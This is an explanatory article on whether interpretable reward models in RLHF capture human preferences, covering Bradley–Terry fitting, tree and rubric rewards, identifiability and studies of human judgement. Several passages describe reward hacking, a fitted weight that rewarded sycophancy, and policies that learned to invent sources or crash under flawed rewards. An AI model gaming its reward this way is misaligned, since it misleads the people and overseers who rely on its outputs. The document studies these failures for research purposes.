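# Interpretable reward models in RLHF: can a readable reward function be trusted to capture human preferences?

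## What is a reward model, and what makes one interpretable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. Developers fit a function, the reward model, to those choices so that it gives higher scores to the kind of output people preferred. They then train the AI system, called the policy, to produce outputs that score well. The reward model is usually a large neural network, and nobody can tell what it rewards by reading its parameters. An interpretable reward model has a form that lets a person see what raises or lowers the score. Researchers disagree about how much this should increase trust in the model.

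RLHF grew out of the difficulty of writing a reward function by hand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function, and the policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. That works for a game with a score, but it is much less clear what formula to write for a robot that helps around the house. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern approach to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring the objective from comparisons instead. Early applications were mostly simulated control problems and games. ChatGPT made the method famous, and according to the RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, RLHF is now one component of "post-training", the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. The other components are imitation of good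 answers and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from comparisons because judging is easier than writing. A person who could not write a good poem about a goldfish can still say which of two is better. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes several ways to collect these comparisons. Some interfaces let people choose a tie, while one that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models had an eight-point scale with no neutral middle. In practice, almost everyone discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which output the person chose and which they rejected.

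Turning these choices into scores requires an assumption about how scores and choices are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has reward 2 and B has reward 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that people choose A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, since only the difference enters the formula. The prediction is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 95% when A's reward is higher by 3.

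Developers fit the reward model by minimising a loss, a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chose A, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if they chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. If 73 people in 100 choose A, the average loss for that pair is lowest when A's reward is about 1 higher than B's. A reward difference therefore measures how consistently people choose one output over another, not how much they care. A trivial improvement that everyone notices will produce a larger difference than an important one that people often miss.

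Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and some researchers use other models. For a game-playing agent, people compare stretches of play, and researchers usually add up the rewards for the individual moments in each stretch before applying the formula. For a language model, developers attach a small final layer to an existing model, and this layer outputs one number for the whole response.

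Then the policy is trained against that number, or more exactly, developers sample responses from it, score them, and adjust it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity they maximise is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved and β sets how much that movement costs. The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that optimises a stand-in hard enough will find the places where the two come apart. Reward hacking is the name for a policy raising its measured reward while the quality that the reward stands for falls. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early because leaving spared them negative rewards.

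A single score makes it hard to find in advance where a reward model goes wrong. Lambert's list of what goes into that score includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) observed that outsiders and companies tested finished language models heavily but did not scrutinize the reward models behind them. There are now many benchmarks for reward models, but a benchmark that counts how often the right answer got the higher score doesn't show why it did. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models for language models, still names interpretability as a limitation of scalar rewards, the most common kind.

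### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

Researchers can try to make a reward model interpretable in two ways. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a 2016 paper on machine learning in general, separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from a model that stays opaque. For a reward model, transparency means restricting the function to a form that people can read and then fitting it. Post-hoc explanation means fitting whatever network works best and then trying to describe the result.

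Decision trees are the oldest readable form considered here. A tree puts each situation through a series of yes-or-no tests that lead to a leaf with its own reward. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, fitted such trees to comparisons of simulated behaviour. Each test asks whether one measured quantity, such as speed, reaches a threshold. The reward for an episode is the time spent in each leaf multiplied by that leaf's reward, summed over the leaves. One can print the whole tree as a list of rules.

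Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, wanted trees that could also take images as input and be trained with standard neural network methods. Each test in their trees is soft, meaning that it sends an input left with some probability and right with the rest. The reward is an average over all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each. This average is difficult to trace because every test contributes to it, so they also tried a hard version that outputs the reward of the single most probable leaf. They report a tension between the soft reward, which gives the policy a smoother signal to learn from, and the hard one, which is easier to read.

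Interpretable reward models for language models commonly use a set of named qualities. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) use a network that first predicts scores for human-interpretable concepts, then predicts the reward from those scores. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looks for the qualities inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal numbers as a small set of active features, which researchers can then try to name. The final layer weighs these features, and a developer can change the weights.

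A rubric is more direct: somebody, or some language model, writes down a list of criteria and gives each a weight. Another language model, the verifier, then judges how well an output meets each criterion. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses rubrics to train agents that write research reports. The verifier scores every criterion from 0 to 4, the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the rubric's reward is their weighted mean:

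R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

If two criteria have weights of 3 and 1, a report that fully meets the first and half meets the second scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/4 = 0.875. This score makes up half of the total reward, and the rest comes from format, citations and use of search tools. Rubrics have become an active area of post-training research. *Rubricon* (October 2026) uses machine-written rubrics to train a nine-billion-parameter model on health questions.

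A rubric need not involve preference data. In most such work, the developers set the weights by hand. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) instead estimate them in *From Constitutions to Control*. They had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution, a long statement of how Claude should behave, into 329 criteria, and kept 89 that mattered in their experiments. They then fitted a weighted sum of the 89 scores to rankings of responses. AI models guided by the constitution produced the rankings, so the weights were not fitted to human choices, though the same procedure would work with people.

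Some methods explain an opaque reward model after it has been trained. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) take snapshots of a policy during training and have a language model propose, in plain words, an objective that would account for the reward. They keep the best proposal, look for the responses whose reward it explains worst, and ask for another. They report that the resulting short, weighted list of objectives captures more than 90% of the reward's behaviour for popular open reward models. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library that traces which components of the reward model's network pushed a score up or down.

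Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should not rely on explanations of this sort where much is at stake, and should build interpretable models instead. She was writing about fields like criminal justice and healthcare, but her argument also applies to reward models, because the policy trains on the network's actual scores, including whatever the explanation leaves out. A person who reads a readable tree or weighted sum is reading the function that does the scoring. The method of Chen and colleagues also needs snapshots of a policy that has already gone through training, so it can find a problem only after someone has paid for the training.

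### Readable inputs and readable rules

A reward function can be readable in its inputs, in the rule that combines them, or in both. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the wider field, uses "decomposability" to mean that one can explain every part of a model, and it makes understandable inputs a condition.

To interpret a reward model, a reader must understand both its inputs and the rule that combines them. The last step of an ordinary opaque reward model is a weighted sum, formally as simple as the one Gaebler and colleagues use, but this readable rule is of little use because it weighs thousands of unnamed internal numbers. Chen and colleagues use plainly worded objectives but allow them to be combined by gradient boosting, a method that adds together many small decision trees. A reader can then understand each objective but not how they trade off. Bewley and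 Lecue's trees are readable in both respects, at least while they stay small and the measured quantities mean something to the reader.

Both kinds of readability come in degrees. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, a 2023 paper on reward trees, uses only tests on one quantity at a time because tests that combine several are far harder to interpret. Few people can keep 89 weights in mind at once, though they can look up any one of them. A simple name and weight can also hide a complicated measurement. For example, Gaebler and colleagues' rubric includes sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A verifier can't reliably detect this from one response, since agreement may be sincere. It therefore compares the response with new ones written after the user's opinion is removed from the prompt, and judges whether the substance changed.

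### The case for readable rewards, and the doubt

Proponents such as Kalra and Brown point out that with a black-box reward, developers often have to run the whole expensive process of reinforcement learning before they can tell whether the reward matches what people want. They can inspect a readable reward first. Kalra and Brown add that inspecting the reward is more useful than inspecting the policy. An explanation of a policy shows what triggers an action, while the reward shows the goal the action was learned to serve, which helps in predicting what the policy would do in a different body or environment. There is also evidence that readability need not reduce performance much. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) found reward trees broadly competitive with neural networks on difficult control tasks.

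When Gaebler and colleagues fitted their weights to rankings made by Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, the weight on sycophancy came out positive. The function therefore rewarded flattery, although the constitution that guided the rankings explicitly discourages it. (With two other models, the weight was near zero or negative.) Anyone reading the list of weights could see that the sign was wrong. The researchers replaced the weight with a penalty before training, and the resulting policies were less swayed by users' opinions. In an ordinary reward model, the same fault would have been spread across unlabelled parameters, and the usual remedy would have been to collect new judgements.

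This is a real advantage, and I see no good reason to deny it.

But it depended on someone having already thought to include a criterion for sycophancy, because people can spot a wrong weight only on a criterion the model includes.

A reward function can be easy to understand and still misrepresent human preferences. Suppose one gives 2 points if a response answers the question and 1 point if it cites a source. A correct answer with no citation scores 2, while a false answer that cites a source the policy invented scores 3. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the function predicts that people will choose the false answer 73% of the time, and training will push the policy towards inventing sources. If the preference data contained no invented sources, the function may still have predicted the choices in it well. Reading the function more carefully would not help, because the reader already understands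 both rules.

Gaebler and colleagues concede much of this about their own, far longer list. Behaviour that the rubric omits is not directly controlled, and optimisation may shift towards it. Errors by the verifier can distort both the weights and the choice of responses to train on. They also say that an interpretable reward cannot settle which priorities a model ought to have. Bewley and Lecue had already made the underlying point more generally. The reward is a proxy for the true quality of behaviour, which only the human judge can access, and it is hard to measure how well the two align without knowing that quality independently. People can see what the proxy is by reading an interpretable reward, but they have to compare it with something else to learn whether it is a good one.

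## What would it mean for a reward function to capture human preferences?

The claim that a reward function captures human preferences can mean at least four things. The first is fit, meaning that the function predicts people's choices. The second is fidelity, meaning that a description of the function, such as a printed list of weights, is true of what the function computes. The third is that the function bases its scores on the reasons people had for their choices. The fourth is faithfulness to preferences, meaning that the function ranks outputs as people would, including outputs unlike any in the data. Developers need faithfulness most, because training drives the policy towards outputs that nobody has compared.

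Evidence that strongly supports one of these claims may barely support the next. Suppose people compare answers to medical questions and choose the more accurate one, and accurate answers in the data happen to contain more technical terms. A network that has learned to count technical terms will predict similar choices well. If its developer describes it as rewarding accuracy, the description is false, so the function has fit but not fidelity. If the developer replaced the network with a printed rule, "one point per technical term", the rule would describe the scoring exactly, but it would still reward technical terms when people had chosen answers for their accuracy.

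A reward function based on people's actual reasons is not guaranteed to be faithful either. Suppose people also like short answers, and a better function gives points for accuracy and subtracts one point for every 50 words. If every answer in the data has between 100 and 300 words, this may match how people trade accuracy against length throughout that range. But the function also scores an accurate five-word answer above an equally accurate 100-word one, and someone asking about chest pain may well want the longer answer.

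A reward function could, in principle, rank every output as people would without using any of their reasons. That would be good enough for a developer who had a way to know the rankings were right. The reasons matter mostly as evidence that the function will agree with people on outputs no one has checked. For example, a function that rewards technical terms may match people's rankings as long as accurate answers tend to use more of them. Once a policy learns to pad its answers with jargon, technical terms no longer indicate accuracy, and a function that scores accuracy itself is more likely to still agree with people.

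Trees and weighted sums have fidelity almost by design, unless their inputs are mislabelled. For example, a criterion called "accuracy" might depend on a verifier that responds to a confident tone.

### What comparisons can settle

Several reward functions can fit the same choices equally well but may differ in every other respect. Identifiability is the question of whether the data could single out one of them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what even infinitely many comparisons would leave undetermined. In their setting, an agent moves from state to state and earns a reward at each step. People choose between two stretches of behaviour, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the total reward of each stretch.

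If people compare possible stretches of behavior of every length, starting anywhere, their choice probabilities determine the reward of every step that can occur. This result relies on very flexible comparisons, including a single step against no steps. If people compare only whole runs from the starting point, the rewards of steps that no run can reach could take any value. Reward can also move between earlier and later steps without changing the choice probabilities, provided that the totals of all runs shift by the same amount. This is called potential shaping.

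Imagine a robot that goes from an entrance to an exit through either a left or a right room. One reward function gives 3 points for leaving the left room and nothing for any other step. Another gives 5 points for entering the left room and subtracts 2 for leaving it. Under both, a run through the left room scores 3 and a run through the right room scores 0, so comparing whole runs cannot tell the two functions apart. Yet most readers would think the first rewards getting out of the left room and the second rewards getting in. Both functions lead to the same best policy, so the ambiguity is unproblematic by the standard of Skalse and colleagues, which is that every candidate leads to the same result in the application. It still matters to someone who reads the function to find out what people value.

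People's mistakes help reveal their reward function, because the rate at which they choose one output over another shows how far apart the rewards are, while perfectly consistent choices show only the order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning some other amount. People who never err will prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10. Noisy choices can distinguish the two cases, though Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

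The case of a language model that receives one score per response is simpler. If p is the probability that people choose response A over response B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

With enough comparisons of every pair of responses to a prompt, one can set one response's reward to 0 and calculate the others. Only a constant for each prompt remains unknown, because the formula uses only differences between rewards and people do not compare responses to different prompts. The constant does no harm here, because the policy only chooses among responses to the prompt it receives, but it can do harm in other tasks. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step does not change any preference between equally long stretches, but the agent now gains 1 point per step until it reaches the goal,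 so it does best by never reaching it.

People do not need to compare every pair of responses. If they compare A with B and B with C, adding the two reward differences gives the difference between A and C. But if no chain of comparisons connects two groups of responses, the data do not determine which group is better. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of the responses a language model could give, so a reward function has to use features of the responses to generalize from those compared to the rest. The data may not determine the weights on those features either.

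Take a reward function with two features, length and thoroughness, and suppose that whenever one response in the data is longer by some amount, it is also more thorough by the same amount. If that amount is d, the difference in reward is

(weight on length) × d + (weight on thoroughness) × d = (sum of the weights) × d

Only the sum of the weights affects the predictions, so weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish them. Suppose the policy then produces a long, empty answer with length 3 and thoroughness 0, and a short, careful one with length 1 and thoroughness 2.

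| Weights on (length, thoroughness) | Reward of (3, 0) | Reward of (1, 2) | Predicted chance that people choose the long, empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| (2, −1) | 6 | 0 | over 99% |

The last row shows that a function that penalises thoroughness fits as well as the others, because its weights also add up to 1.

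Readability helps somewhat here. Anyone who reads the weights (2, −1) will probably reject them, and perhaps (1, 0) too, but they will be relying on a judgement that isn't in the data. Choosing by eye between (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) is much harder, and often the choice depends on the fitting method instead. A method that penalises the squares of the weights will give (0.5, 0.5), while a decision tree limited to one test will use one feature and ignore the other, but the printed function will look equally definite in every case.

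Features in real data are rarely perfectly correlated. When they nearly are, the estimated weights depend on the few comparisons in which the features don't vary together. Asking people to choose between (3, 0) and (1, 2) would do more to determine the weights than a million more comparisons in which they do. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about using a learned reward in a new environment. If the agent can reach very different states there, the rewards assigned to those states will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

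### Formulas that imitate judges

Psychologists faced this problem decades before RLHF, when they fitted weighted sums to clinicians' judgements. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, asked judges to rate people from profiles of scores, then looked for the weights that best reproduced the ratings. One judge rated intelligence from 100 profiles of nine scores each, and the weighted sum correlated 0.95 with those ratings. When the judge rated the same profiles again several days later, the judge's reliability was only 0.88.

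Hoffman refused to conclude that the judge was adding up scores. Ratings that match X + Y match the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY equally well when X + Y is not negative, so they give no reason to think the judge uses one calculation rather than the other. He called such a model a "paramorphic" representation of the judge, a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. Similarly, a paramorphic representation can describe a judge's ratings correctly without showing how the judge produced them.

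Hoffman's two formulas give the same result in every case, so someone who only wanted predictions could use either. The length and thoroughness weights pose a worse problem because they give the same results on the data but different results elsewhere.

Hoffman also showed that a fitted weight can mislead even when the data determine it. Suppose one score correlates 0.4 with the judgements, a second score does not correlate with them at all, and the two scores correlate 0.707 with each other. The best-fitting weights are 0.8 and −0.566. The second score gets a substantial negative weight because it helps to cancel the part of the first that is unrelated to the judgements. He pointed out that it would get this weight even if the judge had never seen it. Someone reading the weights as reasons would conclude that the judge counted a high second score against people. Hoffman proposed a corrected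 measure that multiplies each weight by the score's own correlation with the judgements, which reduces the second score's importance to zero. The correction doesn't help in the length and thoroughness case, where there are no unique weights to correct.

Asking the judges does not settle the matter. Hoffman had them divide 100 points among the scores according to importance. One judge's points agreed closely with the fitted weights. The formula predicted another judge almost perfectly, yet that judge's points differed widely from the weights on three of the nine scores. A counselling psychologist, "Psychologist D", described looking for patterns in which two pairs of scores mattered only if both scores in the pair were extreme. Hoffman built a formula to match this account, and it correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. D had also overstated the importance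 of both pairs. Hoffman rightly warned against generalising from one person, but the case shows that a sincere explanation and a well-fitting formula can differ without either being obviously the truth. A match with annotators' own explanations is therefore useful evidence about their reasons, but not proof.

*Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed a well-known set of clinicians' diagnoses and found that formulas sensitive to the scatter of scores within a profile fitted better than the plain sum. The clinicians may have been looking at patterns after all, but by Hoffman's argument, a better fit wouldn't establish that they used those formulas.

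The psychologist Robyn Dawes found a further reason not to read much into good predictions. Researchers had noticed that a weighted sum fitted to a judge's predictions often forecast the actual outcome better than the judge did. Dawes had argued that the formula kept the judge's valid principles and removed the effects of things such as boredom and headaches. He retracted this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), writing "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to try random weights, each with a sensible sign, and they predicted the outcome about as well as the fitted weights.

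Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and Dawes presented the results again in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. In one study, 80 students acted as judges, predicting the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten pieces of information. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades on average. Weighted sums fitted to the predictions reached 0.50, random weights 0.51, and equal weights 0.60. A formula can therefore forecast grades better than the judges without having learned anything special from them. The results don't show that any weights would work as a model of the judges, because the correlations measure how well each formula forecast grades, not how well it reproduced the judges' predictions.

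Changing the weights in a weighted sum hardly alters the output when they are near their best values, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80, although they give the larger weight to different features. If X and Y correlate 0.5, the two sums correlate 0.93. Dawes concluded that the main thing is to "know what variables to look at". This should reassure developers who set a rubric's weights by hand, provided their goal is prediction.

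This result should be less reassuring to anyone training a policy. Dawes notes that it holds when the features are not negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, because more of one usually means less of the other, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y falls to zero. Optimisation can create this situation, so weights that were nearly interchangeable for prediction can lead to opposite behaviour. If a policy can improve either X or Y equally easily, it will improve only Y under X + 2Y and only X under 2X + Y.

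### When people do not choose as the formula assumes

The examples so far have assumed that the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes how people choose. The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones, which become rarer as the difference in reward grows. If people make a systematic mistake, it becomes part of the fitted reward. Suppose annotators cannot check medical facts and tend to choose the more confident answer. A readable reward function fitted to their choices will have a positive weight on confidence. The weight correctly reflects that they chose confident answers more often, but nobody can tell from it whether they like confidence or were misled by it.

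For agents that act over many steps, one also has to decide what people are judging when they compare two stretches of behaviour. The usual assumption is that they judge the partial return, the sum of the rewards within each stretch. Knox and colleagues propose that they judge regret, meaning how far the actions fell short of the best available ones. When actions have predictable results,

regret = value of the starting state − (reward collected + value of the final state)

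where a state's value is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there.

Their example compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Suppose the crash has a reward of −100 and the scrape −5, and that the scrape was the best possible escape. The speeding car has collected 0 by the end of its clip and the scraped car −5, so the speeding car has the higher partial return. But its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100, while the scraped car's regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. Most people would presumably prefer the clip with the scrape.

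Suppose people do choose the scrape over the approach to the wall, and a developer fits a reward function assuming that they choose by partial return, the total reward along each path. To predict the choice, the function must give the scrape a higher total. It can do this sensibly, by penalising the approach, or wrongly, by rewarding contact with walls, and this comparison gives no reason to favour the first. If the function rewards contact, a reader could see the bonus but could not tell from the function that it came from a wrong assumption about how people choose rather than from the people themselves.

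Knox and colleagues tested both assumptions with a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid of roads. They taught participants the value of each event in dollars, so the true reward function was known, and collected 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average loss on unseen choices was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. The typical probability given to the choice a person made therefore rose modestly, from 50% for a coin toss to about 54% for partial return and 57% for regret. With training sets of about 180 choices or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving, but with smaller sets regret did so more often. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, and without them that model led to driving worse than random.

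Researchers can also try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same kind of game and showed some participants the partial return or the regret of each clip, and trained others to calculate one or the other. Both interventions moved choices towards the intended model, while rewording the question worked only in some settings. Training on partial return carried over to a new game, but training on regret, which participants found harder to apply, did not. The experimenters had taught every group in an experiment the same reward function, so people with the same stated goal produced different preference data depending on the instructions and what the screen showed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they know that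 a system will learn from it. They liken human feedback to survey answers, which depend partly on how the questions are designed.

They add that most RLHF for language models concerns single responses, where the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears. The difference should matter more for systems trained on long sequences of actions. Systematic mistakes remain a problem in both cases.

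No simple model of choice will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. It therefore matters how much damage a small error does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for demonstrations, where people perform a task themselves instead of comparing outputs.

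Their worst case is very bad. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire a thruster, they construct a person who differs from the assumed model by as little as one likes and yet leads the method to a wildly wrong reward. The construction is contrived, because the imaginary person departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues then show that, under a further condition,

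average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of behaviour

The error on the right is a standard measure of the gap between the real and assumed probabilities of each action. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour curves as the parameters change. If c is large, a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the reward.

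Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They built a policy that imitated ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, in which players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the assumed model of human choice moved closer to this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell. This suggests that improving models of human choice can make inferred rewards more accurate, though the condition fails in some simple navigation tasks.

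The result also assumes that the data identify a single true reward. In the length and thoroughness example, moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) changes no predicted probability. There is no curvature in that direction, so no positive c exists and a bound of this kind cannot apply. Even a small error in the parameters may be unsafe, because some environments amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

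Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner always faces degenerate solutions if it infers people's rewards and mistakes together and favours the simplest combination that explains the data. The annotators who chose confident medical answers show why simplicity is a poor guide. They may have wanted accuracy and mistaken confidence for it, or they may simply have liked confidence. The second explanation is shorter and would make a very readable reward function, even if the first were true.

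## What have decision-tree reward functions revealed?

Researchers have fitted decision trees to comparisons of simulated driving, flying and video games, and several trees rewarded the wrong thing. Some of the faulty trees still produced policies that performed perfectly under training conditions. In those cases, researchers could find the fault only by reading the tree or changing the conditions.

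### Fitting a tree to comparisons

A comparison is a judgement about a whole run of behaviour, but a tree needs a reward for each moment. Bewley and Lecue get from one to the other in stages. They first estimate a value for each run, so that the runs people chose more often have higher values. (They use Thurstone's model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.) They then share each run's value equally among its time steps. A leaf's reward is the average share of all the steps that fall in it:

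reward of a leaf = sum over runs of (steps in the leaf × value of the run / length of the run) / total steps in the leaf

Suppose two runs of ten steps have values of 20 and 5, or 2 and 0.5 per step. The better run spends eight steps near a goal and two far from it, and the worse run does the opposite. The leaf for "near the goal" then has a reward of (8 × 2 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 1.7, and the leaf for "far from the goal" has a reward of (2 × 2 + 8 × 0.5)/10 = 0.8.

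The tree starts as a single leaf. The algorithm tries every measured quantity and every threshold that occurs in the data, and chooses the split that makes the shares within each leaf most alike. It repeats this until the tree has 100 leaves. Then it removes splits one by one and keeps the version with the lowest sum of prediction error and a small penalty for each leaf.

Sharing the credit for a run equally among its steps is a crude assumption, since a person may choose a run because of one moment in it. It also means that a leaf is rewarded for anything that tends to accompany good behaviour. Bewley and Lecue also tried regression, which does not share the credit equally, but the results were brittle because a leaf could get an extreme reward when one very good run had passed through it for a single step.

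They tested the method on four simulated tasks, using about 600 comparisons per task, roughly an hour of one person's time. When a program made the comparisons using the task's own reward function, policies trained on the trees nearly matched policies trained on that function. They also ran an online survey in which 62 people compared ten pairs of runs per task. The resulting trees worked for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but not for the other two tasks.

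In one of the failures, a car had to drive around obstacles to a goal that appeared in a random place. Under the trained policy, the car sometimes reached the goal and sometimes drove straight ahead with the goal behind it. The top of the tree was sensible. It gave the highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one for being within 5.84. Lower down, the tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor in line with the starting position. When the car was inside the corridor and far from the goal, the tree rewarded it for facing away from the goal.

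Bewley and Lecue traced both errors to the data. The car always started facing right, which made goals on the right easier to reach, so most successful runs stayed in the corridor. Successful cars also tended to turn away from the goal at first to get around an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove directly at the goal and got stuck for a long time. Time steps facing away from the goal were therefore more likely to come from successful runs.

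This kind of error is called causal confusion, in which the reward function treats something that accompanies good behaviour as if it made the behaviour good. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features, noisy comparisons and an incomplete view of the situation can all make it worse. Policies trained on a confused reward tended to behave in ways not found in the data, which scored well on the learned reward and badly on the true one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

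Bewley and Lecue also collected comparisons while the policy was still training, with one of them as the judge. In the landing task, they first fixed the tree after 100 episodes. It rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the policy learned to crash. When they spread the same number of comparisons over 190 episodes, the final tree penalised descending faster than a certain speed, and the landings became softer. Reading the first tree explained the crashes, but correcting the tree required judging the policy's later behaviour.

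### Trees for flying jets

In their follow-up, Bewley and colleagues changed how the tree grows, choosing each new split to most reduce the number of comparisons the tree predicts wrongly. They tested this on three simulated jet-handling tasks, using 30 measured quantities they had chosen with help from aerospace engineers. In each experiment, a program with a known reward function made 1,000 comparisons.

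They measured how much worse a policy did than one that used the true reward, as a fraction of how much worse a random policy did. A result of 0 is therefore as good as having the true reward, and 1 is no better than chance. These are the medians of ten repeats:

| Task | Neural network | Tree, new split rule | Tree, old split rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase another jet | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
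| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

Using trees of about 20 leaves reduced performance somewhat, though not by much on two of the tasks. (A negative result is possible because a learned reward can guide the policy better along the way than the true reward does.) On the formation and runway tasks, the new trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the neural networks did but still led to worse policies.

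Bewley and colleagues then examined their best tree for the chase, which had 17 leaves. The true reward included a large penalty for flying below an altitude of 50. The tree had learned this limit, and the policy broke it in only 8 of 500 runs. The researchers could also trace the penalty to the comparisons that produced it. The leaf for flying too low contained 30 time steps from four runs. In 49 comparisons between a run that had visited this leaf and one that had visited its neighbour, the program had always chosen the second. It would be very hard to trace a neural network's reward in this way.

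The true reward was highest at a distance of 20 from the other jet, but the same tree had no test on distance below 43.3. It also tested quantities that were not in the true reward. Yet the policy that used this tree did slightly better than one that used the true reward. The missing distance was a real error in the reward function, but a reader who expected it to produce a worse policy in this task would have been wrong.

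A program made all of these comparisons, rather than pilots. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, which covers the same tasks, explains that collecting preferences from real pilots would have been costly and complicated. The trees still performed well until about 20% of the program's choices were wrong. That is encouraging, but the program's errors were random, and people's errors are less likely to be.

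### Soft tests

Trees like these need someone to supply meaningful quantities such as altitude. A threshold on a single pixel of an image would say almost nothing, so each test in Kalra and Brown's soft trees weighs the whole input:

probability of going left = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of input numbers, w holds a weight for each of them, b is an offset, and β sets how sharp the test is. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it, and

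soft reward = sum over leaves of (probability of reaching the leaf × reward of the leaf)

A small change in any weight changes this reward only slightly, so researchers can train the whole tree at once with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and no longer need separate stages.

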